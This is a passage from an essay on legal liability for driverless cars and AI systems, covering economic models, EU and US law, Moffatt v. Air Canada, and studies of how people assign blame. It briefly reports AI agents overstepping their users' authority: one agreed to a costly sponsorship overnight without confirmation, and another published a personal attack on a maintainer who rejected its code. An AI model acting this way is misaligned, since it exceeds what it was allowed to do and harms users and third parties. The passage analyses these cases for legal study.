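The rule affects which car Ana buys. In Shavell's figures, spending $1,000 more on a safer car would prevent 0.025 accidents on average. That would save society $1,250, but under either of the first two rules Ana would save only $625, so she would buy the less safe car. If makers paid the state, she would save the full $1,250 and buy the safer one. She would also drive less, because each mile would cost her twice as much in expected accidents.

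Under Shavell's rule, Ana and Ben together bear $100,000 for an accident that did $50,000 of damage. Because they are strangers who choose their cars and mileage separately, each will take enough care only if each faces the whole cost. The $100,000 total would be excessive if they made those choices together.

One objection is that the rule leaves victims uncompensated. Shavell would have them rely on their own insurance, which he considers cheaper than compensating them through lawsuits. Guerra and colleagues reply that paying victims is fairer, and that people who will receive nothing have no reason to sue. Ana and Ben could also save $50,000 between them by hiding the accident. Shavell expects driverless cars to record their collisions electronically and would require the recording systems to report them.

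Shavell's claim that strict maker liability changes nothing depends on who the victims are and what buyers know. Ana is both a car buyer and a potential victim, and he assumes she understands how safe each car is, so makers have to offer her some safety even without liability. Pedestrians cannot put this pressure on makers. In the earlier example, where buyers will not pay for strangers' safety, strict maker liability cuts the total cost from $1,000 to $500. Shavell thinks strict liability with a defence when victims are careless may work tolerably well where one side suffers nearly all the harm. His proposal is therefore best suited to collisions between driverless cars, and pedestrians can keep their own claims.

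### Driverless cars alongside human drivers

Driverless cars will share the road with ordinary ones for decades, so the rules for human drivers affect who buys a driverless car. *Car accidents in the age of robots* (De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues, 2021) models a single company that sells driverless cars to people who could drive themselves.

Suppose the redesigned car from the example now drives itself. Its maker spends $200 a year on precautions, and the car causes $300 of expected harm. An attentive driver in an ordinary car spends $50 on care and causes $600 of expected harm. Each person who switches to the self-driving car saves society $150 a year, but whether anyone switches depends on the liability rules.

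| Rule for drivers | Rule for the maker | Most a driver would pay to switch | Maker's cost | Does the driver switch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Negligence | $50 | $200 | No |
| Negligence | Strict liability | $50 | $500 | No |
| Strict liability | Negligence | $650 | $200 | Yes |
| Strict liability | Strict liability | $650 | $500 | Yes |

Under negligence, a careful driver already owes no damages, so switching to a driverless car saves only the $50 of effort. A strictly liable driver who switches also avoids $600 in expected damages. But if drivers are strictly liable and the maker is liable only for negligence, people may switch too readily. They would buy the driverless car even if it caused $600 of harm, although the total cost would then be $800 rather than $650.

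De Chiara and colleagues therefore favour strict liability for both. Strict liability also gives the maker a better reason to invest. An improvement that prevents $100 of harm saves a strictly liable maker $100, but it saves nothing for a maker that already avoids liability by taking the required care. The table shows an extreme outcome under negligence. De Chiara and colleagues show that, under a further assumption about costs, the maker does sell driverless cars but still invests too little.

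De Chiara and colleagues suggest strict liability while the technology is developing and negligence once it has matured. Where victims can do a lot to avoid accidents, negligence has the advantage of giving them a reason to be careful. In the paper's model, the maker charges a single price for the car, with no fee per mile, so customers drive too much. To give users a reason to drive less, De Chiara and colleagues would have them pay the state after an accident, in addition to the damages the maker pays the victim.

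The case for strict liability is weaker for cars that people still drive part of the time. In *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?*, Langlais and Li (2024) model a monopolist whose machines switch between autonomous and human control. They find that no combination of strict liability and negligence is best for output, research and welfare, partly because the monopolist sets its prices and research budget for its own profit, and liability law is poorly suited to correcting that.

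### Adjusting existing law

Herbosch thinks courts can get most of the benefit by adapting rules they already have. Developers would face something close to strict liability. Deployers would be liable for negligence, and the better they understood the system, the more care they would owe. A doctor who had been clearly warned about the limits of a simple classification tool would have to be very careful about relying on it, while a person riding in a complex autonomous car could not be expected to foresee as much.

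His most specific proposal is to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which carries strict liability, rather than a design defect, which courts judge by whether the design was reasonable. The firm behind the credit-scoring software could then be strictly liable for harm caused by its skewed training records, but not to the fruit picker, whose loss was purely financial.

Herbosch would also let victims who had no say in the use of a system claim against both its developer and its deployer. Sharing the loss this way would help with inattentive users. In the example where 60 percent of users ignore the road, suppose the maker had to pay half the damages when a user was careless. A redesign would then save the maker an average of $370 per car instead of $160, so it would spend the $200 on the redesign.

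### When the liable party cannot pay

The threat of damages has little effect on a company that could not pay them. Suppose a maker has sold 10,000 cars of the old design to attentive users, and the expected harm of $600 per car now takes the form of a 1 percent chance each year that a software fault causes a $600 million disaster. The redesign would cut that chance to one in 300. If the maker has only $100 million, it can lose no more than that, so the redesign would cut its expected damages from $100 per car to $33, and the maker will not spend $200 per car to save $67.

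Compulsory insurance for the full $600 million could restore the incentive. If premiums matched the risk, the redesign would cut them from $600 to $200 per car, and the maker would adopt it. But the insurer has to be able to tell the two designs apart, because if it charges the same premium for both, the redesign saves the maker nothing. Shavell expects insurers to observe the mileage and risk of driverless cars easily. That is plausible for a car with a long accident record, but less so for new software that may fail once in a hundred years.

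Some makers will have closed by the time their machines cause harm. Guerra and colleagues suggest that courts could treat the use of an obsolete machine as negligence in itself. They also suggest regular inspections, since some users won't know how old their machine is. Inspectors could withdraw a dangerous machine's certificate.

Users may also be unable to pay. Someone with no savings and no insurance has little financial reason to spend $50 on attention, although Guerra and colleagues write that the efficiency of their rule does not depend on users' assets. If that person carelessly injures a pedestrian, the manufacturer owes nothing under the rule, even if it could pay, and the pedestrian gets no compensation. Guerra and colleagues describe a different rule, which Hay and Spier proposed in 2005, that makes the manufacturer pay when a user cannot.

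A compensation fund is another way to pay such victims. If every maker contributes the same amount per car, the fund gives no maker a reason to redesign its cars. Contributions that vary with each maker's accident record would do better, though they have the same problem as insurance premiums when accidents are rare.

### Liability and innovation

Strict liability can drive a useful product off the market. In the earlier example, the developer earned $200,000 from its product but would have had to pay for $300,000 of unavoidable harm. Herbosch proposes spreading some of the cost across society through compulsory insurance or public subsidies, though he argues for this on principle and does not test it against data.

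A fixed subsidy would give the developer more reason to prevent harm than a cut in its liability would. Either a subsidy of slightly more than $100,000 or a halving of liability would keep the product on sale. With the subsidy, the developer would still save a dollar for every dollar of harm it learned to prevent, but with half the liability, it would spend no more than 50 cents to prevent a dollar of harm.

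The best evidence on how liability affects innovation comes from medicine. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied a sharp rise in liability risk for American companies that supplied polymers for medical implants. Innovation in implants fell substantially, but patenting of the polymers did not change significantly.

Lawsuits against device companies had more mixed effects. Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that companies introduced fewer new products in the kinds of device that attracted lawsuits, including companies that were not sued. They found no such decline in other kinds of device and no slowdown in patenting. They also report that the lawsuits appear to have led companies to develop safer devices. Whether patients were better off depends on whether the missing products would have done more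 good than harm, which a count of new products does not measure.

The polymer study shows why it matters where in a supply chain liability falls. If a supplier earns $50,000 a year from implant companies but expects $80,000 a year in damages and legal fees, it will stop selling to them, even if the implants are well worth having. An implant company could keep its supplier by agreeing to cover the supplier's damages, but only if it has the money. A company that sells a general-purpose language model could make the same calculation about customers who build medical software. Guerra and colleagues treat everyone who designs, programs and builds a machine as a single maker, so their model cannot be used to work out how to divide the cost among them.

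## Establishing after a harm who is legally answerable

A liability rule gives people a reason to take care only if courts can work out afterwards who did what. This is hard when a person gives an instruction, software chooses the steps, and a company holds the only record of them. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) retells a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman couldn't pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

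Someone investigating such a case would ideally work in this order:

1. Preserve the logs and other records.
2. Reconstruct who set the goal, who made each choice and who could have intervened.
3. Find out what each party knew or should have known.
4. Match the facts to a legal claim.
5. Divide the damages.

An injured person often has to choose whom to sue, and on what grounds, before seeing any records, so rules about evidence can determine the outcome of the case.

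### Preserving the records

In the Davos case, the useful records are Heyneman's instructions, the agent's messages, the sponsorship terms, and any warning or approval screen he saw. For the fruit picker's loan, they are her application, the score, the cut-off in force that day, the version of the software, and the time the clerk spent on the file. The version matters because the firm may have updated the software since, and running her application through the newer version could produce an approval and hide the original mistake.

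Yao points out that the company most likely to be liable often controls the main evidence. It may have logged very little, or only what helps its case. Courts can respond with an *adverse inference*, assuming that missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to produce it. They can also shift the burden of proof to that party. Yao argues that courts should treat poor logging as evidence of a defective design.

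The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) gives courts similar powers. It replaces the EU's 1985 rules on defective products and applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Once an injured person has shown that their claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant does not, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. A company that never kept a log has no log to disclose, but the injured person may still benefit from another presumption, which applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the person can show that a defect is likely.

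Sometimes the records belong to a company outside the lawsuit. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that Germany's new law lets courts order disclosure from third parties, including software suppliers. However, these third parties can refuse to reveal trade secrets, and the court does not presume a defect if they refuse. A manufacturer whose supplier keeps the logs may therefore face less pressure than one that keeps its own.

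The injured person still has to make a plausible case before seeing the evidence. At a parliamentary hearing described in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), Germany's consumer federation asked for victims to have a right to disclosure before they sue. The law professor Gerhard Wagner saw little need for one, because companies would show their evidence early to discourage hopeless claims. That is plausible for a company with logs that help its defense, but a company with damaging logs would do better to wait and see whether the victim sues.

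### Reconstructing the decision

In the Davos case, Heyneman set the goal, and the agent chose the contacts and the terms. Whoever designed the agent had already decided what it could do without asking him. The only person who could have intervened that night was asleep. An investigator who looked only for the last human instruction would find Heyneman's request and miss the design decision.

The investigator would compare the bank's written policy, which names the clerk as the person who decides, with logs of how long clerks spent on each file and how often they overturned a recommendation.

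Test results, complaints and warnings between companies can show what each party knew. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) will require developers of software that materially influences important decisions, including lending, to tell deployers about its known limitations and the categories of data used to train it. Developers and deployers will both have to keep records for at least three years. If the scoring firm had warned the bank that the training data contained few seasonal workers, the bank could hardly argue later that it had no reason to check its refusals of those workers.

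This duty covers only known limitations, so a firm that never tested its software on seasonal workers may have nothing to report. The investigator also has to ask what a reasonable firm would have discovered. If the bank broke the record-keeping rule, the fruit picker could not sue over it, because only Colorado's attorney general can enforce that rule.

### Sorting cases by how the person and the software interacted

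Yao's framework, published in June 2026, links this reconstruction to existing law. A court would look at the particular step that caused harm and ask four questions that the log should answer:

- Did a person set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of smaller goals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the software's stated capabilities and the permissions it had?
- Did the software take a high-risk step, such as an irreversible or legally significant one, without asking for confirmation?

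The answers place the step in one of three groups: using software as a tool, planning jointly with it, or *autonomous drift*, in which the software departs from any goal the person set. Yao divides joint planning into cases where the software carries out the person's goal and cases where the person follows the software's advice.

| Interaction | Example | Closest existing law | Who would usually be liable |
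|---|---|---|---|
| The person controls each step | A calculator | Product defects and warnings | The maker, if the tool is defective |
| The person sets the goal and the software chooses the means | The Davos agent | A client and an independent contractor | The developer or deployer, unless the user approved the means |
| The software advises and the person acts | Lawyers who filed court cases invented by ChatGPT | A professional relying on a consultant | The professional, if the software made its uncertainty clear; otherwise the developer may be liable too |
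| The software drifts | A companion chatbot that starts encouraging self-harm without any request | An employee who abandons the job to do something else | The developer, under strict product liability |

The Davos sponsorship was a way of pursuing Heyneman's goal, so Yao would not call it drift. The developer or deployer might be liable for letting the agent commit to large payments without a spending limit or a confirmation screen. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent authority to sign contracts, he would share the fault.

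One incident can include several kinds of interaction. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had used its blog to attack them personally after they rejected its code. The agent's operator had told it to find bugs, submit fixes and blog about its work, but reportedly did not review the post. Yao treats the original instructions as joint planning and writing the attack as a shift towards drift. Publishing without confirmation was a separate design problem. The operator's liability would depend partly on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs.

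The comparisons with contractors and employees are weaker than they look. A client usually escapes liability for a contractor's methods, but the injured person can still sue the contractor. Nobody can sue an AI agent, so Yao puts the developer or deployer in its place. That may be sensible, but it is a policy choice that doesn't follow from contractor law. The line between an unauthorised method and a new goal is also arguable, because a lawyer could describe the blog post as an attempt to get the code accepted. Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework against real case outcomes.

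### Negligence by the company that uses the software

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, is a simple example of a company being held liable for software it deployed. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt booked two flights, but the airline refused a refund because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule.

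Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this argument "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

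Moffatt won on *negligent misrepresentation*, which covers careless false statements that someone reasonably relies on. Claimants can recover purely financial losses this way, but it would not obviously help the fruit picker, who did not act on a false statement. The airline offered no evidence of the correct bereavement fare, so the tribunal drew an adverse inference and accepted the figure Moffatt remembered from a phone call. It awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

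The case is a weak guide to harder disputes. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, and the tribunal found carelessness without examining how the chatbot had been tested. *Moffatt* doesn't settle whether a company with good test results could successfully argue that it took reasonable care and the chatbot still made a mistake. According to Yao, California's AB 316 has since ruled out a simpler defence, so companies that develop, modify or use AI can't escape liability merely by showing that the system acted autonomously.

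Air Canada had no employee checking the chatbot's answers. Mayrhofer (2025) argues in *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions* that a company that does put a person between the software and the customer must also organise carefully how the two work together. She writes mainly about German law, which requires a company to take safety measures that are possible and reasonable. Victims have good reason to pursue the company, since it is usually easier to identify than the employee and has more money.

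Mayrhofer uses experiments to show which measures are possible. In one, doctors' diagnoses were about 77 percent accurate without AI advice, but only 55 percent accurate when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggested that doctors resist bad advice better if they form their own opinion before seeing it. In another experiment, people comparing the lengths of objects were correct about 98 percent of the time on their own. They followed wrong advice in 27 percent of tasks when they thought it came from AI, and in 19 percent when they thought it came from people. Correct advice from a second AI system reduced these errors, as did telling people that the task was important.

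Whether a precaution is reasonable depends partly on its cost, so Mayrhofer uses the Learned Hand test, which weighs that cost against the harm the precaution is expected to prevent. Suppose a hospital reads 10,000 scans a year with AI, and having doctors record their own opinion first costs $4 a scan, or $40,000 a year. If this prevents ten missed diagnoses that would each cause $10,000 of harm, the hospital should do it. But if the doctors and the AI tend to miss the same things, it might prevent only two, and $40,000 would be too much to spend to avoid $20,000 of harm. Mayrhofer would also expect more from a wealthy market leader than from a start-up.

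A patient would struggle to prove any of this. They would need to know how the software worked, how the doctors used it and how the hospital organised them, and the hospital holds all that information.

### Product liability in Europe

As in American product liability, a claim under the EU directive requires a defect that caused harm, but not carelessness. Software now counts as a product, and the recitals in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) make clear that this includes AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider how any ability to learn after release affects the product.

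Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale, but not if it comes from software, or from a missing safety update, that was still within their control. They can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although member states may remove this defence in some cases.

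The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for professional property and data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss on their own, so neither the fruit picker nor Moffatt could use it. It also does not make a company liable merely for using a defective product that someone else made.

Member states must put these rules into national law by 9 December 2026. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that only Hungary had done so by June. Germany published its act in October. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had still not published a draft on 4 December. Products already on the market stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification can bring one under the new rules.

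In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to give victims similar help with disclosure and proof in claims based on carelessness. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and Micallef Grimaud (2026) writes in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* that it formally did so later that year. National law still governs these claims.

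Even that proposal might not have helped victims when AI only advised the person who acted. Its drafters reasoned that victims could trace such harm to a human act. Mayrhofer replies that finding the act is easy, but the victim must also show that it was careless and that proper care would have prevented the harm.

### Treating software like an employee

Replacing an employee with software can reduce a company's liability even if it makes nobody safer. Suppose a bank's clerks carelessly cause $50,000 of harm a year for which the law allows compensation. Under American law, the bank generally has to pay because it employs them. If the bank carefully chooses and tests software to replace the clerks, and the software causes the same harm, a negligence claim against the bank may fail, leaving its customers to bear the $50,000 annual loss.

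In *Employed Algorithms* (*Duke Law Journal*, 2022), Diamantis argues that some companies are already automating quickly to limit their liability. He proposes treating an algorithm as a company's employee when the company has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it. The company would then be liable for harm the algorithm caused, just as it would for a human employee.

Laws like AB 316 stop a company from blaming the software, but the victim may still have to prove that the company itself was careless. Diamantis's proposal would remove that burden. It would be easiest to apply to a company that builds and runs its own software. In the loan case, the bank chooses the cut-off and earns the interest, while the software firm controls the model, so a court would have to decide whether the bank, the firm or both employed it.

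An employer is liable for an employee's act only if the employee did something wrong, a rule that is hard to apply to software because it has no intentions or duties for a court to examine. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts look instead at what the system does. A court would treat the system's goals as a stand-in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for care. It would then draw a graph linking the system's actions to the developers, deployers and users who shaped them. Courts would still have to decide how many safety features are enough.

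Treating machines like employees would change less in Germany, where the law is less strict on employers than in France. Mayrhofer explains that German employers are liable for their workers' wrongs only if the employers themselves were at fault, although the law presumes that they were.

### Contracts that shift the loss

The company that pays the victim may not bear the final cost. Suppose a patient wins $50,000 from a hospital after an error by its diagnostic software. If the software firm agreed to cover such losses, the hospital can recover the $50,000 from the firm. If the contract instead caps the firm's liability at one year's fees, say $5,000, the hospital bears the other $45,000. An investigator should read these contracts early, because they affect which company can afford to settle.

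Some laws limit these arrangements. Under the EU directive, companies cannot use a contract to reduce what they owe an injured person. They can still divide the loss among themselves, and a small software firm can get a manufacturer to waive its right to recover compensation for a faulty component. Colorado will go further in discrimination cases by generally cancelling agreements that protect a developer or deployer from liability for its own conduct, though both can still buy insurance.

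### Dividing the damages

Suppose a person suffers a $100,000 loss, and the court finds the user 60 percent at fault, the deployer 30 percent and the victim 10 percent. The victim bears $10,000 for their own fault and can recover up to $90,000. If the user has no money or insurance, the amount the victim can collect depends on the liability rule. Under *several liability*, each defendant owes only its own share, so the victim can collect up to $30,000 from the deployer. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect the full $90,000 from either defendant, which can then try to recover the other's share.

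| Situation | User pays | Deployer pays | Victim recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both defendants can pay | $60,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 |
| The user cannot pay; several liability | $0 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| The user cannot pay; joint and several liability | $0 | $90,000 | $90,000 |

If the user pays nothing toward a $100,000 loss, several liability leaves a victim who was 10 percent at fault with $70,000 of it. Joint and several liability makes a deployer that was 30 percent at fault pay $90,000. A compromise would divide the user's unpaid $60,000 share between the deployer and the victim in proportion to their fault, so the deployer would pay $75,000 and the victim would bear $25,000.

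Under the EU directive, companies liable for the same defective product are jointly and severally liable. A manufacturer owes no less when a third party contributed to the harm, though a court may reduce the award if the victim was at fault. If the deployer in the example were also the manufacturer of a defective product, the user's 60 percent share would not reduce what the deployer owed the victim.

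On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a law replacing Colorado's 2024 AI Act. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it. In lawsuits under the state's discrimination laws, courts must divide fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed to the violation. The law creates no new joint and several liability but leaves existing rules in place.

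A developer is liable only if the deployer used the software in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to, and the software materially influenced the decision. If the firm sold its scoring software for car loans and the bank used it for mortgages without the firm's agreement, the bank could not shift any liability to the firm. The law creates no new right for individuals to sue, so the fruit picker would need an existing discrimination claim, for example that the software's treatment of seasonal work unlawfully disadvantaged people of her ethnic origin.

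No formula produces percentages such as 60, 30 and 10, and defendants have good reason to dispute them. Under several liability, a deployer that persuades the court to shift 20 percentage points of fault from itself to the penniless user saves $20,000, and the victim loses that amount. Under joint and several liability, the deployer would still owe the victim $90,000. A deployer that keeps the logs is well placed to argue that the user was mostly to blame.

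## Whether blame falls on the right party

A court that applies strict liability can make someone pay for harm without deciding that they deserve blame. Blame also requires control and knowledge, and when a machine has done part of the work, there may be nobody with enough of both. People may blame someone who had too little control or knowledge.

### The responsibility gap

A *responsibility gap* is a harm for which no person seems to have had enough knowledge or control to be fairly blamed. The term goes back to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which begins with ordinary machines. The operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, and so has control over it. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to the house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

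Matthias argues that this division breaks down for machines that learn:

1. A person is responsible for a result only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently.
2. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its own behaviour, so its maker can't predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
3. Often the operator can't supervise it either, because it works too fast, has more information, or is there because no expert is available.
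4. Society can't do without such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.
5. When such a machine causes harm, it is therefore sometimes unjust to hold anyone responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is an office tower whose lifts learn traffic patterns by trial and error. A lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer supplied a sound learning program, but the lift has since changed its own settings. Because trial and error inevitably produces some errors, Matthias doesn't count this error as a product flaw.

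The simplest reply is that people chose to use the machine knowing that it would make mistakes. On this view, blame doesn't require knowledge of the particular event. The lift company can't say who will be stranded, but it can expect that somebody will be, just as a developer can expect some failures when its tests allow for them. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but he treats this as separate from responsibility for the particular wait. He also dismisses failure rates because they don't guarantee against error. That is true, but a company that knows the rate can hardly claim that it didn't expect failures.

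Makers also choose how much control to give up, which casts doubt on the claim that learning takes control away from them. The lift company could let the lifts learn where to park while a fixed rule sends one to anybody who has waited three minutes. If the company left out that rule, it was partly responsible for the executive's wait. As with Abungu's argument about opaque designs, though, some tasks may have no safer design. Matthias's claim that society has no alternative is more plausible for a vehicle exploring Mars than for a lift. His argument also applies less well to systems that stop learning before release, because the maker can test the exact version it sells.

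A third reply is that people can accept responsibility in advance: anyone who sends a machine to act for them would first have to agree to answer for what it does. On this view, responsibility does not always depend on control at the time of the harm. This works well for settling who must explain the harm and pay compensation, but less well for settling who is to blame. Matthias imagines a robot pet that learns to save battery power by galloping, then runs into a small child. An owner who had agreed to answer for the robot would owe the child's family compensation, but if nobody could have expected the galloping, it is hard to see what the owner did wrong.

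The legal scholar Daria Kim objects to calling AI systems autonomous. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency* (2023), she argues that a machine-learning system fits a statistical model to data, and that people can still control the risks of using it. She therefore calls the resulting harm "AI-mediated" instead of "caused by" AI. She thinks the main difficulty is that many people's conduct contributes to the harm, and that talk of autonomy discourages courts and lawmakers from tracing that conduct. She notes that in 2017 the European Parliament suggested exploring a legal status for robots, but by 2020 it had decided this was unnecessary because harm involving AI is "nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with the systems".

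Kim is right that human conduct lies behind every such harm, but some of it may be blameless. Fifty engineers could each make a reasonable choice and together produce a system that hurts someone. A gap therefore remains when nobody could have foreseen even the kind of harm, no better design was available, and nobody was careless. Such cases existed before machine learning. Matthias describes a technician who steers a Mars vehicle by remote control through a sandstorm and loses it in a hole. He says nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. Learning machines may make these cases more common, but the replies suggest they are much rarer than he thought.

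### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries that people will too easily blame a nearby human for harm caused by a system that person barely controlled. Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measured the Airbus's speed. The autopilot could not work without reliable readings, and the flight computer switched to a mode that no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to keep the plane up. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, but one of the pilots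 on Flight 447 pulled it up.

The aircraft's design made the mistake harder to correct. The two pilots' control sticks did not move together, so neither could feel that one was pushing forward while the other pulled back. The wings' angle to the air should have been about 3 degrees, and a stall begins at about 10. When the angle reached 41 degrees, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning resumed. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

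The pilots had the authority to save the plane and, at first, enough time, but they did not understand what was happening. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where pilots mainly monitor the automation. Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the tubes on this model, but this aircraft still had the old ones. French investigators cited the crew's responses, their training and the feedback from the aircraft's systems, but Elish writes that American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

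She traces part of the problem to regulation. American rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If a confusing handover then causes the pilot to fail, the autopilot has still met its standard, and only the pilot appears to be at fault.

The pilots did make the fatal mistake of not lowering the nose, a basic response to a stall, but their case still shows how an account of an accident can leave out other people's mistakes. Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses after technicians entered commands in a certain way, and press reports blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians couldn't see the malfunction, and that nearly two years passed before the accidents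 became public, by which time investigators had found fault with the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones to form mainly just after a well-publicised accident, as when early coverage of the 2018 Uber crash turned to the safety driver.

Elish's worry is compatible with Matthias's, because the public may blame the operator for an accident even if nobody deserves the blame.

### When a person and a machine both make a mistake

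In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) tested whether people blame the human more than the machine. In their first study, 786 Americans recruited online read about a car with a main driver and a second driver who was supposed to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either driver could be a person or a machine. In one story, the main driver stayed on a course that would kill a pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene, so both were at fault. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death. The answers to the two questions were similar, and the table combines them.

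| Main driver | Second driver | Blame for main driver | Blame for second driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 74 | 74 |
| Person | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Person | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

The machine got less blame when it shared the car with a person, although it had done the same thing. Participants were not generally lenient towards machines. In a second story, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved into a pedestrian. Participants gave a person who did this a blame score of 87 and a machine 84.

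The published version, by Awad and Levine (2020), added two studies with descriptions styled as newspaper articles. In both, a person and a machine again shared control of the car and both made a mistake. Among 375 participants, the person scored about 11 points higher than the machine. In a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the difference was only 2.6 points, compared with 17 in the first study. That difference was still unlikely to be due to chance, and 33 of 40 demographic groups blamed the person more.

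Awad and Levine infer that juries may let carmakers off too lightly, and suggest that federal safety standards may be needed. A difference of 2.6 points is weak support for that. The direction of the difference may also depend on the situation. In a 2021 experiment, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado found that participants blamed automated drivers more than human ones.

### Where the machine's share of the blame goes

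People sometimes blame the AI system itself, which cannot be a defendant or pay damages. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to that share when somebody else has to take it. They recruited 199 American adults online to act as jurors, and each judged two of four invented cases:

- a scammer uses a fan's cloned recordings of an influencer to fake her kidnapping;
- a man with a kidney condition follows a friend's AI-written diet, adds a fast that the friend suggested, and ends up in hospital;
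- an editor uploads an author's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reveals parts of it to other users;
- an AI agent deletes another business's data while fixing a restaurant's website.

Each victim lost $100,000. The participants first learned a simplified legal test of fault, which required a lack of care that led to a foreseeable harm. The experiment then had three phases:

1. Participants divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI itself.
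2. The researchers told them that the AI was not a legal person and could bear no fault. Participants divided the fault again among the other three.
3. Participants learned legal rules that turn percentages of fault into money, and divided it once more while a calculator showed who would have to pay.

Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check in both cases, 69 (36 percent) gave the AI some fault in at least one. Three of them gave the same answers about the leaked novel in the first phase but differed in the second.

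| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, first phase | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, second phase | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B, second phase | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, second phase | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A gave the AI's whole share of the blame to its deployer. Juror B increased everyone's share in proportion. Juror C moved the AI's share, and some of the deployer's, to the victim and the user.

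These choices could matter a great deal to the author of the novel. If a court deducts the victim's share of fault, the author can recover up to $90,000 under Juror A's division but only $75,000 under Juror C's. If the user has no money and the deployer owes only its own share, the author collects $55,000 or $30,000. (Joint and several liability would help with the user's unpaid share, but not with fault that a juror moved to the author.)

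Nguyen and colleagues call the shift of the AI's share of blame to the victim or user "blame leakage" and measure it in two ways. If the deployer should have absorbed the AI's entire share, as Juror A thought, blame leaked in 71 of 97 answers (73 percent). If Juror B's proportional increase was acceptable, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27 percent).

The higher figure depends on the view that a deployer should answer for everything its AI does. About a quarter of the 97 answers came from the kidnapping and diet cases, which the researchers wrote so that the deployer did not contribute to the harm. A juror who takes fault away from the AI in those cases has good reason not to assign it to the deployer. The lower figure is more persuasive, but the study had no comparison group that simply divided the fault a second time, so some jurors may have changed their answers just because they reconsidered.

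Learning about the money made little difference. When one of the legal rules contained a threshold, participants crossed it in only 10 of 258 answers. One participant who did cut the victim's fault from 50 to 49 percent, just enough to avoid a rule that denies compensation to victims with half the fault, while giving the same reasons as before.

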